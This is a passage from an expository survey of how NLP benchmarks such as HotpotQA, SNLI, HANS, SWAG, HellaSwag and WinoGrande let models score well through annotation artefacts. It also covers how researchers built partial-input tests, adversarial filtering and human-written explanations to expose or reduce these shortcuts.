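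$$P^{\text{joint}} = P^{\text{ans}}P^{\text{sup}}, \qquad R^{\text{joint}} = R^{\text{ans}}R^{\text{sup}}, \qquad F_1^{\text{joint}} = \frac{2P^{\text{joint}}R^{\text{joint}}}{P^{\text{joint}}+R^{\text{joint}}}$$

Suppose a model correctly answers "Malfunkshun" and marks four sentences, three of which are among the five supporting facts. Its precision on the sentences is 0.75 and its recall is 0.6, so its joint F1 is 0.67. If its answer shared no words with the right one, the joint score would be zero regardless of which sentences it marked.

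In the standard setting, the model receives the two original paragraphs mixed with eight distractors that a search program picks for their similarity to the question. Yang and colleagues' own model had an F1 of 59.0% for answers, 66.6% for supporting facts and 41.4% for both. On a sample of 1,000 questions, crowdworkers scored 91.4% for answers and 82.6% for both.

In *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019) built a model that could not combine information from different paragraphs. They started from BERT, a language model that Google had trained on a very large amount of text and that researchers could train further for a particular task. Their version read each of the ten paragraphs separately, proposed an answer from it and estimated the probability that it contained no answer. It then returned the answer from the paragraph with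 the lowest estimate. The model scored 67.1%, compared with 69.8% for the best published model.

For example, one question asks for the former name of the animal that a nature reserve was set up to protect. A model is meant to learn from one paragraph that the reserve protects bonobos and from another that bonobos used to be called pygmy chimpanzees. But only one of the ten paragraphs is about an animal, so a model can answer from that paragraph alone.

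Min and colleagues sorted 100 questions of the linked type by hand. They set aside four because the recorded answer was wrong or ambiguous.

| Why one step is or isn't enough | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Two steps needed | 27% | In which city is the university where Ralph Hefferline was a professor? (Several universities appear.) |
| Weak distractors | 35% | Which government position did the actress in a certain film hold? (Only one actress held one.) |
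| Redundant detail | 26% | Which industrialist, known as the father of modern American shipbuilding, founded Kaiser Ventures? (It has one founder.) |
| Only one step in the question | 8% | When did a certain album come out? |

Yang and colleagues had estimated that about 6% of their questions needed only one of the two paragraphs. Weak distractors don't explain the whole difference, since the last two rows of the table, which don't depend on the distractors, add up to 34%. Yang and colleagues' sample also included comparison questions, which were harder to answer in one step. On the comparison questions that clearly needed both paragraphs, Min and colleagues' model did little better than chance.

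Min and colleagues also tried to repair the benchmark by choosing distractors likely to mislead their own model. Its score fell from 67.1% to 46.8%, but recovered to 60.1% after retraining with such distractors. When the model had to search all of Wikipedia, its score fell to about 38%, largely because the search often missed the right paragraphs. *MuSiQue* (2021), a later dataset, built its questions by joining single-step questions so that the answer to one formed part of the next, and kept combinations that required connected reasoning.

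These findings bear directly on HotpotQA's supporting facts. Min and colleagues gave graduate students 200 of the linked questions with one of the two original paragraphs missing. The students scored 82.1%, compared with 87.4% for another group who had all ten paragraphs. This deletion test on people shows that much of the marked evidence was unnecessary for the answer. A model could therefore pick the only animal mentioned and still mark sentences about the nature reserve, because workers tended to mark such sentences. It would get full credit for an explanation that played no part in its answer, because the joint score measures whether the answer and the sentences are both right, but not whether the answer depends on the sentences.

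### Labels given away by the hypothesis

Crowdworkers wrote the hypotheses for SNLI, Stanford's corpus of NLI pairs, by taking a photo caption as the premise and writing one hypothesis for each label. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta et al., 2018) found that the workers' habits revealed many of the labels. One caption describes a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. For entailment, a worker replaced the details with a vague number, writing that there were at least three people on the dock. For neutral, the worker added a motive, writing that the woman was selling the sticks to help provide for her family. For contradiction, the worker used a negation, writing that she was *not* taking money for her sticks.

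Gururangan and colleagues trained and tested a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone, using single words and pairs of adjacent words. On SNLI it was right 67.0% of the time, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI, a later dataset with premises from sources such as fiction and telephone calls, it scored 53.9% and 52.3% on the two test sets, compared with about 35% for the most common label.

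Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, independently got 69.0% on SNLI with a neural network. To find the words responsible, they computed how often a hypothesis containing a word $w$ had the label $l$:

$$p(l \mid w) = \frac{\text{count}(w,l)}{\text{count}(w)}$$

If a word carried no information about the label, this share would be about a third for each of the three labels. These words have some of the most lopsided shares.

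| Word | Label | Share | Occurrences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | contradiction | 100% | 52 |
| sleeping | contradiction | 88% | 108 |
| cat | contradiction | 84% | 49 |
| tall | neutral | 93% | 44 |
| because | neutral | 83% | 23 |
| instrument | entailment | 90% | 20 |

Most of the photographs show someone doing something, so annotators could quickly contradict a caption by writing that the person is asleep. "Cat" probably became a sign of contradiction because many of the pictures show dogs. Length also helped predict the label, since half of the hypotheses with twelve or more words were neutral. Some of these habits may have come from the instructions, which used a picture of two dogs running through a field. The example answers were that there are "animals outdoors" (entailment) and that some puppies are running "to catch a stick" (neutral). "Outdoors" and "animal" were among the strongest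 signs of entailment.

Poliak and colleagues tested a model that was given only the hypothesis on ten NLI datasets, and on six of them it clearly beat always guessing the most common label. The cause differed between datasets. In one, a program had created false hypotheses by replacing words, which often broke the grammar. Of 50 hypotheses that the model correctly labelled as not entailed, only 20% were grammatical, compared with 88% of 50 that it correctly labelled as entailed.

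In another dataset, models judge whether the participants in an event had certain properties. The hypothesis-only model scored 86.6%, above the best published result of 80.6% for models that used the premise. It correctly accepted "Experts were sentient" and rejected "The campaign was sentient". Both can be judged without the premise, because experts have feelings and campaigns don't. Poliak and colleagues regard this as a different kind of bias, because the model may have used knowledge about the world rather than a quirk of the dataset.

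Gururangan and colleagues then divided the SNLI test set into items their hypothesis-only classifier got right ("easy") and wrong ("hard"). The best of three full models scored 93.4% on the easy items and 72.7% on the hard ones. They concluded that such models rely heavily on artefacts. They also doubted that deleting the easy items would solve the problem. If a researcher removed every contradiction containing "no", the word would appear mostly in neutral and entailed hypotheses and become a new artefact. Some later benchmarks nevertheless automated this kind of filtering.

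Give-away words can also make a model's highlights partly match a person's when the model hasn't compared the sentences. Suppose the premise is that a man is playing a guitar and the hypothesis is that he is sleeping. A person explaining the contradiction would mark "playing" and "sleeping". A model that had only learned to associate "sleeping" with contradiction would depend on that word, so its highlight would match half of the person's. Deleting "sleeping" might also change its answer, as a faithful highlight requires. Deleting "playing a guitar" from the premise is a more revealing test, because it should affect a model's answer only if the model compares the sentences.

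### Word overlap between the two sentences

A hypothesis-only test cannot detect a shortcut that relies on comparing the premise with the hypothesis. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models treated shared words as a sign of entailment. They described three versions of this shortcut, each a special case of the previous one, and counted the examples in MultiNLI's training set that would support or contradict each version.

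| Shortcut: assume that the premise entails | Pair it gets wrong | Supporting | Contradicting |
|---|---|---|---|
| any hypothesis made from its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor" / "The doctor paid the actor" | 2,158 | 261 |
| any unbroken sequence of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced" / "The actor danced" | 1,274 | 72 |
| any complete grammatical unit in it | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" / "The artist slept" | 1,004 | 58 |

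Training on this data does little to stop a model from using the shortcuts. McCoy and colleagues therefore used templates to generate 30,000 new pairs, which they called HANS. Each shortcut gives the right label for only half of the pairs that test it.

"Right for the Wrong Reasons" (2019) introduced HANS, a test set that detects whether models use a shortcut: assuming that a sentence entails any hypothesis made from its words. The paper tested four models trained on MultiNLI, including BERT, which scored 84.1% on the ordinary MultiNLI test set. All four labelled nearly every HANS pair as entailment. They were almost always right on the pairs where the shortcut works, but in most cases scored below 10% where it fails, although guessing would have given 50%. BERT did better than the others on some sentence types. It scored 39% on pairs like "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" and "The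 actor saw the doctor", where the first sentence does not entail the second. But it scored 0% when the hypothesis only swapped subject and object, as in "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".

Crowdworkers scored 76% on the test and three linguists scored 97%, so it was not unreasonably hard. The crowdworkers did about equally well on both halves, so they were evidently not using the same shortcut as the models.

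BERT probably had the grammatical knowledge it needed, since other research had found that it could tell subjects from objects. McCoy and colleagues mainly blamed the training data, and tested this by adding 30,000 HANS-like pairs, about 8% of the original training set's size. Most of the models then did very well on HANS, and BERT's score on MultiNLI didn't drop. When they left some sentence types out of the added data, the results on those types were mixed. BERT did well with certain new adverbs, but it scored 0% on passive sentences that do entail the hypothesis, perhaps because it had learned that passives never do.

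### Arguments with a missing assumption

A task from 2017 seemed less open to such shortcuts, because models had to identify an assumption that the argument left unstated. Suppose someone argues that a library should open on Sundays because many people work from Monday to Saturday. The reason supports the claim only if those people would use the library on a Sunday. The model chooses between two candidate assumptions, called warrants, one of which makes the argument work.

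*The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (2017) introduced the dataset and tested several simple methods. One, a language model that compared the probabilities of the two warrants' wording, did no better than guessing on the test set. The paper presented such failures as a sign that the task could not be solved from words and phrases alone.

Two years later BERT reached 77%, three points below the average for people without training. Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, found this surprising and traced the whole result to statistical cues in the dataset. If a certain word appears more often in right warrants than in wrong ones, for example, a model can score above chance by picking warrants with that word. Niven and Kao built an adversarial version of the dataset in which the cues occur equally often in right and wrong warrants,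 and every model they tested fell to chance (50%). The failures of earlier methods had therefore shown only that those methods missed the cues.

### What a partial-input test can prove

A hypothesis-only classifier's score of 67% on SNLI proves that the hypotheses carry information about the labels, but doesn't identify that information. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2020), a survey of weaknesses in NLI data, notes that a score above chance hints at misleading correlations without revealing what they are. The information may not be an artefact at all, as the example of the sentient experts shows.

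Raina, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *Analyzing Multiple-Choice Reading and Listening Comprehension Tests*, trained a system on questions from school English exams and their four answer options, without the passages. It scored 59.1%, where guessing would give 25%. They attribute this to world knowledge, such as knowing that a charity is likely to help sick children, but their experiment doesn't rule out artefacts in the way examiners write the options. On a set of debate speeches, the same system scored exactly 50%, because the set has equal numbers of speeches for and against each topic, so the topic alone doesn't help predict the answer.

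Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) argue in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* that a near-chance score from a partial-input baseline doesn't show that a dataset is free of trivial patterns, because a pattern may be visible only in the full input. In this invented dataset, the four combinations are equally common.

| | Hypothesis mentions "crying" | Hypothesis mentions "playing" |
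|---|---|---|
| Premise mentions "camera" | contradiction | entailment |
| Premise mentions "train" | entailment | contradiction |

Each word on its own appears with each label half the time, so a model given only the premise or only the hypothesis scores 50%. A model given both can score 100% by memorising four word pairs, without understanding any of the sentences. Feng and colleagues found such patterns in both artificial and real data. Their examples from SNLI include four contradictions in which the premise mentions a camera and the hypothesis has a child crying. In three of them, the child in the premise is smiling, which justifies the label. In the fourth, a girl is showing a small child her camera, and no one is smiling. The word overlap that HANS exposes is a broader pattern of the same kind, since it exists only between two sentences.

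A model given the full input may not depend on a cue, even when the cue certainly exists. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, took items that a partial-input model labelled correctly and edited the part that model had not seen so that the correct label changed. In the earlier example, this would mean keeping the hypothesis that a man is sleeping and changing the premise so that he is asleep. A model that ignores the premise would still answer "contradiction". Srikanth and Rudinger found that models trained on the full input did use the edited context, even when the unedited part strongly suggested the original label.

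This weakens the conclusion that Gururangan and colleagues drew from the easy and hard items. Hard items may be hard for several reasons, and a model can use the word "sleeping" as a cue while also reading the premise. It doesn't overturn the HANS results, because McCoy and colleagues directly tested a different shortcut, using pairs on which it fails. The failures they reported were in models from 2019 or earlier that were trained on MultiNLI, and their retraining experiment showed how much those failures depended on the training data.

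Researchers still use both kinds of test. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) includes a hypothesis-only model in its work on reducing artefacts. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) applies the distinction to models that read a record of an AI agent's steps and judge where the agent went wrong. It treats a successful partial-input test as evidence that a cue exists, and tests separately whether the judge follows that cue. This second test moves the cue elsewhere in the record but leaves the agent's error in place, so any change in the judge's answer must be due to the cue.

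## 2018–2020: benchmarks that leave out the needed knowledge

A question without a passage gives a model no text to match words against, so the model has to use knowledge it already has. In 2012, Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, proposed the Winograd schema challenge, a test based on this idea. He wanted something better than the Turing test, in which a chatbot can do well by joking, changing the subject or claiming to be somebody else.

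### Pronouns that need common sense

The challenge is named after Terry Winograd, who wrote the first example in 1972, "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." The model has to decide who "they" are. Replacing "feared" with "advocated" changes the answer from the councilmen to the demonstrators, so a model that always picks the first group mentioned gets only one of the two sentences right. Readers work out both answers from what they know about how councils and demonstrators usually behave.

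Winograd schemas are hard to write. Levesque gave an example that is too easy, in which women stopped taking pills because "they" were pregnant. Pills cannot be pregnant, so "they" must mean the women. *CommonsenseQA* (Talmor, Herzig and colleagues, 2018) reports that only about 150 schemas were available. COPA, a similar test in which a model picks the likelier cause or effect of an event, had 1,000 questions. At the only Winograd contest, in 2016, the best of four entrants scored 58%, below the 90% required for a $25,000 prize.

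Neural models needed thousands of training questions, so researchers paid crowdworkers to write them. In SNLI, crowdworkers' writing habits had already made many labels easy to guess. Researchers tried several ways to prevent this in the benchmarks of 2018 and 2019.

### Wrong options that fit the question

For CommonsenseQA, Talmor and colleagues controlled the answer options. They started from ConceptNet, a database of 32 million links between everyday concepts, such as the link recording that a gambler is capable of losing money. They built the questions in four steps:

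1. A program picks a source concept, such as "river", and three other concepts that have the same relation to it. Waterfalls, bridges and valleys are all places where ConceptNet locates a river.
2. A crowdworker writes three questions that mention the source concept. Each of the three other concepts must be the right answer to one question and a wrong answer to the other two.
3. Two other workers try each question, and the researchers keep it if at least one of them answers correctly.
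4. A program searches Google for the question together with each option. It drops the question if the right option turns up in its own results much more often than the wrong options do in theirs.

One of the river questions is "Where can I stand on a river to see water falling without getting wet?" The answer is a bridge. Associating rivers with bridges doesn't help much, because rivers are also associated with waterfalls and valleys. The worker has to add knowledge that separates the three, in this case that a bridge keeps people dry.

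Of 14,991 questions, 9,500 survived. These are the test scores on this first version, which has three options per question.

| Method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 33 |
| Reading-comprehension model with web snippets, trained further on CommonsenseQA | 37.1 |
| The same model without the further training | 42.0 |
| Choosing the option whose words are most similar to the question's | 42.5 |
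| GPT | 54.8 |
| People (majority of five) | 95.3 |

GPT, OpenAI's first large language model, had been trained on a collection of books before Talmor and colleagues trained it on their questions. Its score rose to 90.0% when they replaced the related wrong options with random concepts, so most of the difficulty came from the related options.

GPT also did better, at 66.8%, when the test questions used source concepts it had not seen in training. Talmor and colleagues suspect that familiar concepts, which usually help a model, here misled models that memorise. For example, a model that has learned to answer "waterfall" to a question about rivers would struggle with one whose answer is "bridge".

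### What the failure of web search shows

The reading-comprehension model received 300 search snippets for each question, 100 for each answer option, and still did no better than a crude comparison of words. One explanation is that people seldom write down what everyone knows. Someone who hears a lawn mower is probably near it and at street level, but few web pages are likely to mention this.

Retrieval scored low partly because the fourth step of the construction had removed the questions that a search could answer, so the low score doesn't prove that the web lacks the knowledge. When Talmor and colleagues put those questions back into the development set, the model's score on the set rose from 41.6% to 47.7%. Its score on the restored questions alone was 66.3%.

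The model may also have been at fault, since it had learned to read on trivia questions and got worse with further training. *A Knowledge Hunting Framework for Common Sense Reasoning* (2018) even recommends web search for Winograd schemas, arguing that there is too much common sense to store in a database or a neural network. GPT had learned only from text, so its score also suggests that text contains much of the required knowledge, or at least word patterns that go with it.

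### One missing fact, or a missing event

OpenBookQA, another benchmark from 2018, comes with a "book" of elementary science facts. Each question requires one of these facts and another that the book omits. For instance, to work out that a suit of armour conducts electricity, a model can look up the fact that metals conduct electricity, but the fact that armour is made of metal has to come from outside the book. A deletion test can therefore cover the fact about metals but not the one about armour.

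Abductive NLI, from 2019, leaves out the middle of a story. The model receives two observations and chooses the more plausible of two explanations for what happened between them. For example, the observations might be that Ana left a cake on a low table and that she later found crumbs all over the floor. The explanations could be that her dog was in the room and that her sister was abroad. Neither follows from the observations, and choosing between them depends on knowing that dogs eat food they can reach.

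These benchmarks label the correct option but don't supply the knowledge needed to explain why it is correct. CoS-E later added human-written explanations to CommonsenseQA, and WorldTree supplied sets of facts for school science questions.

### Adversarial filtering in SWAG

*SWAG* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018) used a program to write the wrong options, so that models could not identify them from crowdworkers' writing habits. Each of the 113,000 questions is based on two consecutive captions of a video. The model is given the first caption and the subject of the second, and chooses the most likely continuation from four options. One question begins "On stage, a woman takes a seat at the piano. She", and the options include "nervously sets her fingers on the keys" and "sits on a bench as her sister plays with the doll."

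A program's writing has habits too, which a model could learn to recognise. Zellers and colleagues therefore used a procedure they called adversarial filtering, which keeps the wrong endings that a classifier cannot easily tell from real ones:

1. A language model writes 1,023 different endings for each question, and the program provisionally assigns nine of them to it.
2. The program randomly puts 80% of the questions in a training set and 20% in a test set.
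3. A classifier learns from the training set to distinguish real endings from generated ones.
4. The program applies the classifier to the test set and looks for easy wrong endings, which are those that score lower than the real one. It replaces up to two per question with endings from the pool that the classifier rates higher.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat with a new random division each time, until the classifier does little better than guessing.
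6. Crowdworkers read the real ending and five of the survivors. The researchers discard generated endings that are gibberish or that the workers like best, and keep three as wrong options.

In symbols, a wrong ending $x_{i,j}^-$ for question $i$ is easy if

$$f_\theta(x_i^+) > f_\theta(x_{i,j}^-)$$

where $x_i^+$ is the real ending and $f_\theta$ is the classifier's score. Suppose the real ending about the piano keys scores 0.6, and two wrong endings score 0.1 and 0.2. The program might replace them with endings that score 0.5 and 0.7. On the next round a newly trained classifier has to find some other difference between real and generated text, and the program then removes that one.

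The classifier combined four small networks that used features such as an ending's length, its common words and how predictable its wording was. Zellers and colleagues chose features of style because style should be unrelated to what happens next in a video.

Filtering removed the simplest artefacts. A classifier that counts words and short phrases scored 29.0% on SWAG, close to the 25% expected from guessing, although the same type of classifier had reached 67.0% on SNLI from the hypotheses alone. However, one model given only the endings reached about 43% on SWAG, and Zellers and colleagues acknowledged that subtle artefacts probably remained. The best model scored 59.2%, compared with 88% for people.

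### Why SWAG fell to BERT

SWAG came out in August 2018. BERT appeared that October and scored over 86% on it, almost as high as people. In *HellaSwag*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) investigated how BERT had scored so high.

BERT's accuracy fell from 86.7% to 74.8% when the captions were removed and it saw only the four endings, so it could usually pick the real ending without knowing what came before. When the captions were restored and the words within each ending were shuffled, its accuracy was less than ten points below the original 86.7%. With the captions removed and the words shuffled, BERT still scored 60.4%, more than the best earlier model had scored on complete questions.

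BERT also learned SWAG quickly. With 64 training examples it passed the 59% that the earlier model had reached with the full training set, but it needed more than 16,000 to approach human accuracy. Zellers and colleagues concluded that BERT was mainly learning from these examples to recognise the style of machine-written endings.

The small networks used for filtering had missed these differences in style. A stronger filter alone would not have been enough. When Zellers and colleagues filtered SWAG's generated endings again with BERT as the classifier, BERT's accuracy levelled off at about 75%, because the old language model wrote so differently from people that it had produced too few convincing endings. When GPT wrote the endings, filtering brought BERT's accuracy below 30%.

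### Stronger filters in HellaSwag and WinoGrande

HellaSwag, the successor to SWAG, used GPT to write wrong endings and BERT to filter them. Its 70,000 questions come from video captions and WikiHow, a website of how-to articles. In one WikiHow question, a wrong ending advises drivers to stop at a red light for no more than two seconds. It is on topic and reads smoothly, but anyone who knows about traffic lights will reject it.

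The length of the endings greatly affected how well people and BERT could pick the real one. Short video endings were hard for BERT but also for people, who at first scored only 60% on them. Crowdworkers then removed realistic fakes over several rounds, which raised human accuracy to 94%. In longer endings, GPT had more chances to make a mistake that people would notice, but at three sentences BERT could detect the fakes too, so Zellers and colleagues settled on two sentences for the WikiHow questions.

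On HellaSwag, BERT scored 47.3% and people scored 95.6%. In one question, the task is to continue a piece of advice about blaming technology for unfinished homework. BERT chose an incoherent ending about flying at high speed on a plane and needing a traffic report, perhaps because planes and laptops are both technology. A version of BERT trained on SWAG scored only 34.6% on HellaSwag, which supports the view that it had learned about one dataset rather than about everyday events in general.

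*WinoGrande* (Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) returned to Winograd's format with about 44,000 problems written by crowdworkers. Each is a sentence with a blank and two candidates to fill it. A problem of this type could be "The bottle didn't fit in the bag because the _ was too tall", where changing "tall" to "small" would change the answer from "bottle" to "bag".

Their filter, AfLite, removes whole problems instead of replacing wrong answers. *A Review of Winograd Schema Challenge Datasets and Approaches* (2020) describes how it works:

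1. RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, converts each problem into a list of numbers.
2. The program trains many simple classifiers on these lists, each on a different random part of the data. The classifiers are linear, which means that they can only weight the numbers and add them up.
3. The program finds the problems that more than 75% of the classifiers solve and discards the easiest.
4. It repeats the procedure on the problems that remain.

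Filtering removed problems that many simple classifiers could solve, because such problems probably contain a cue that recurs across the dataset. On the remaining 12,282 problems, the best model scored 79.1% and people scored 94%.

AfLite also damaged the paired design that had made Winograd's schemas hard to cheat on. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) points out that it often removed one sentence of a pair and kept the other, so slightly more than half of the problems that remain have no twin. If only the sentence whose answer is the bottle was kept, a model that always picks the bottle gets full credit, whereas with both sentences it would get one right and one wrong.

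### Hard for one model or hard in general

Filtering a benchmark against a model makes the benchmark's questions target that model's weaknesses. BERT's 47.3% on HellaSwag therefore partly reflects how researchers selected the incorrect endings, and it does not measure the share of everyday situations that BERT could handle. A model with different weaknesses might find the same questions easy without knowing any more about the world.

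Zellers and colleagues had some evidence against this last possibility. Although they had filtered against BERT, it still did better than every other model they tried, including GPT at 41.7%. They also tried weaker filters on the WikiHow questions. With the smaller version of BERT as the filter, the larger version scored 63%, which was higher than before but far from solving the task.

These results show that the models of 2019 shared weaknesses, but those weaknesses need not reflect a lack of common sense, because the models had learned in similar ways from similar text. Zellers and colleagues accepted that later models might succeed by finding new artefacts, and proposed that researchers then use those models as the filter for another dataset. Sakaguchi and colleagues likewise called for datasets that change as models improve. Scores from successive versions are hard to compare, however,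 because each version leaves out whatever the latest filter could solve.

### Learning the annotator

Filtering also doesn't change who wrote the questions. Ten of the 122 people who wrote questions for CommonsenseQA produced more than 85% of them. A model could learn those ten people's habits from the training set and then be tested on questions written by the same people.

Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) studied this problem in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, using CommonsenseQA, OpenBookQA and MultiNLI. Models did better when given the annotator's ID, and could identify the most productive annotators from the examples those annotators wrote. They often did worse on examples by annotators absent from the training data. Geva and colleagues recommended using different annotators for the training and test sets. This would show whether a model relies on individual annotators'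 habits, though it would miss habits that most annotators share.

### Faulty questions and irrelevant openings

Ernest Davis surveyed more than 100 benchmarks of common sense in 2023 and found that poor-quality items were widespread. In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2026) used the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash to check all 10,042 questions in HellaSwag's validation set, which most researchers use for testing. They compared a sample of the model's judgements with those of two human annotators. The model agreed with the annotators about as well as they agreed with each other.

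| Problem | Share of questions |
|---|---|
| At least one wrong ending is wildly implausible | 85.1% |
| Grammatical errors or typos in the wrong endings | 68.6% |
| Grammatical errors or typos in the opening | 30.9% |
| Grammatical errors or typos in the right ending | 24.1% |
| More than one ending is acceptable | 8.0% |
| The recorded answer is not the best one | 1.1% |

One wrong ending recommends "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl seats" for a car. Newer models easily detect GPT's mistakes, which BERT failed to detect in 2019. The right ending also differs in length from the wrong ones. Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, scored 72% when the right ending was the longest and 59% when it was not.

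Chizhov and colleagues then repeated the test that had revealed the flaw in SWAG. They removed the opening of each question or replaced it with "Lorem ipsum", a meaningless filler text. On average, ten models gave the same answer with and without the opening on about 68% of the questions. On 18% of the questions, all ten models chose the correct answer without the opening, which would almost never happen by guessing.

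HellaSwag's answers might have been in the models' training data, but this would not explain why so many wrong answers also stayed the same. Pythia, for example, gave the same wrong answer both times on 39% of the questions. It seems to have favored certain endings whatever came before them.

The 68% may include cases where a model used the opening but chose the same ending it would have chosen without it, just as an NLI model may read a premise it doesn't need. The figure therefore doesn't show that models ignore the opening in two thirds of cases. The drop in accuracy is easier to interpret. Google's Gemma 3 12B scored 79.2% with the opening and 64.6% without it, so the opening helped, but the model could get most of its score above chance from the endings alone.

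WinoGrande did better on this test. Without the sentence, Gemma scored 49.8%, about the 50% expected from guessing, because the two nouns alone don't show which one belongs in the blank. But Gemma scored only 58.9% with the sentence, so its score could not fall far before reaching chance. The result rules out a preference for certain nouns, but models may still use cues within the sentence.

### How well the benchmarks still separate models

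Models have closed most of the performance gaps these benchmarks exposed. The later scores below come from different research groups and test settings, so small differences between them mean little.

| Benchmark | People | Best model at launch | Later scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAG | 88% | 59.2% | 86.7% (BERT, 2018) |
| HellaSwag | 95.6% | 47.3% | about 92% (Qwen 2.5 32B) |
| WinoGrande | 94% | 79.1% | 91.2% (UNICORN); 87.5% (GPT-4) |

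In 2019, Zellers and colleagues extrapolated from existing models that reaching human accuracy on HellaSwag would take 100,000 years of training on a single graphics processor unless methods improved. Qwen 2.5 32B, which anyone can download, now comes within a few points of human accuracy.

HellaSwag can still distinguish a weak model from a strong one, since Llama 3.2 1B scores 62%. It is much less useful for comparing scores near the top, because about 8% of its questions have more than one acceptable answer, which is larger than the gap between Qwen's score and the human score. Scores also depend on the method of scoring. Qwen scores about 92% when it is given all four endings and names one, but about 84% when researchers take the ending to which it assigns the highest probability.

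WinoGrande leaves slightly more room for improvement, with scores collected in *WinoWhat* (2025) ranging from 66.6% for Pythia 12B to 87.5% for GPT-4. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* doubts that even the highest scores reflect common sense, and says UNICORN reached 91.2% "despite little progress in commonsense reasoning."

*BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) reports that by March 2026 the leading models were close to human accuracy on most of the older tests. Tang wrote 100 new questions on which their scores still differed. One asks whether to walk or drive to a rental agency across the street to return a car. Models that recommend walking account for the distance but not for the need to bring the car. Across ten attempts at each question, GPT-4o scored 39.7%, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 80.3% when allowed to reason at length first.

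Tang chose types of question that language models were known to get wrong, so, as with HellaSwag, a low score partly reflects that choice. Tang also did not formally measure how well people answer the questions. They look easy, but people initially scored 60% on HellaSwag's video captions, before the researchers removed the ambiguous endings.

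## 2018–2021: explanations that supply the missing knowledge

The answer to the question about returning a rental car is right because you have to bring the car with you, but there is no passage in which an annotator could mark that reason. From 2018, researchers paid people to write such reasons down, starting with natural language inference, where highlights had already failed for one of the three labels.

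### Why a highlight was not enough for SNLI

Annotators cannot mark what a premise lacks, so Wiegreffe and Marasović regard the words marked in neutral pairs as only a step towards a written explanation. They advise against evaluating models with human highlights that don't point to the label.

*e-SNLI* gives another reason, which applies to every label: a highlight doesn't show how the marked words are related. Suppose a model labels a pair as entailment and highlights "person", "woman", "mountain" and "outdoors". It may have learned that a woman is a person or, incorrectly, that a person is a woman. The highlight also doesn't show whether the model matched "mountain" with "outdoors" or with something else.

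The dataset covers all of SNLI's roughly 570,000 pairs, with one explanation for each training pair and three for each validation or test pair. The 6,325 crowdworkers saw each pair's correct label and followed different rules depending on the label.

| Label | Words to highlight | What the sentence must explain |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | At least one in the premise | Every part of the hypothesis that does not appear in the premise |
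| Contradiction | At least one in each sentence | At least one conflict |
| Neutral | Only words in the hypothesis | At least one thing the premise leaves open |

In one neutral pair, the premise is that a woman stands behind a laughing child in a swing, and the hypothesis is that a young mother is playing with her daughter. The worker wrote, "Child does not imply daughter and woman does not imply mother." The instructions also asked for sentences that make sense on their own, such as "Anyone can knit, not just women."

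Many workers saved effort by copying both sentences into a formula such as "Just because [premise] doesn't mean [hypothesis]". Camburu and colleagues used a program to find these explanations, about 11% of the total, and replaced them with new ones. They then graded 1,000 explanations by hand and found an error rate of 9.6%. The rate was 19.6% for entailment, partly because workers often explained only one of several required parts.

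### Guessing the explanation from the hypothesis

Camburu and colleagues tested whether a model could guess explanations from the hypothesis alone as easily as Gururangan and colleagues' classifier had guessed labels. They trained one network to predict the label and another to write the explanation, then checked the first 100 test items by hand. The first network got 66 labels right, while the second scored only 6.83 out of 100, with partial credit for incomplete explanations.

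They concluded that artefacts make a correct label about ten times easier to produce than a correct explanation. This exaggerates the contrast, because their networks often failed to produce correct explanations even when given both sentences. A network that also received the premise labelled 80 of the same 100 pairs correctly and explained about 28 of those correctly. Without the premise, correct labels fell by less than a fifth and correct explanations by about three quarters.

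A model that sees only the hypothesis is much better at predicting the label than at generating a correct explanation, partly because a good explanation usually mentions something in the premise. Even a model that gives a correct explanation may have chosen its label from the hypothesis alone, since a network with two outputs can produce the label and the explanation separately.

Camburu and colleagues also compared two setups. In the first, a network predicted a label and then generated an explanation for it. In the second, one network generated an explanation and another predicted the label from that explanation alone.

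| Design | Label accuracy (%) | Correct explanations in the hand-checked sample (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Label only | 84.0 | – |
| Predict, then explain | 84.0 | 34.7 |
| Explain, then predict | 81.6 | 49.8 |
| Explain, then predict, with attention | 81.7 | 64.3 |

Explaining first gave better explanations but slightly lower accuracy. The order was not the only difference, because the researchers had tuned the predict-first network for label accuracy and the explain-first networks for explanation quality. Attention accounted for another 14 points of the improvement in explanations.

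Camburu and colleagues argue that the explain-first design gives more reason to trust that a correct label has the right basis, since the second network receives only the explanation. The same argument had been made for Lei and colleagues' selected words, and it has the same weakness, because the text passed to the second network can reveal the label without being the basis for it. Given human explanations, the second network predicted 96.8% of the labels correctly, which was possible because people word their explanations differently for each label. The first network could arrive at "neutral" through a shortcut and write "Just because", and the second could recover the label from those two words. According to Wiegreffe and Marasović, e-SNLI's explanations still largely follow 28 label-specific templates, even after the least informative explanations were removed.

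The hand-checking was necessary because automatic scoring didn't work. Only about a third of the predict-first network's explanations were correct, but they scored 22.4 on BLEU, a measure of how many short word sequences two texts share. One person's explanation scored 22.5 when compared with two other people's. *Formal Proofs as Structured Explanations* (2023) notes that later papers still compared 50 to 100 of e-SNLI's explanations with a model's by hand.

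### CoS-E and CAGE

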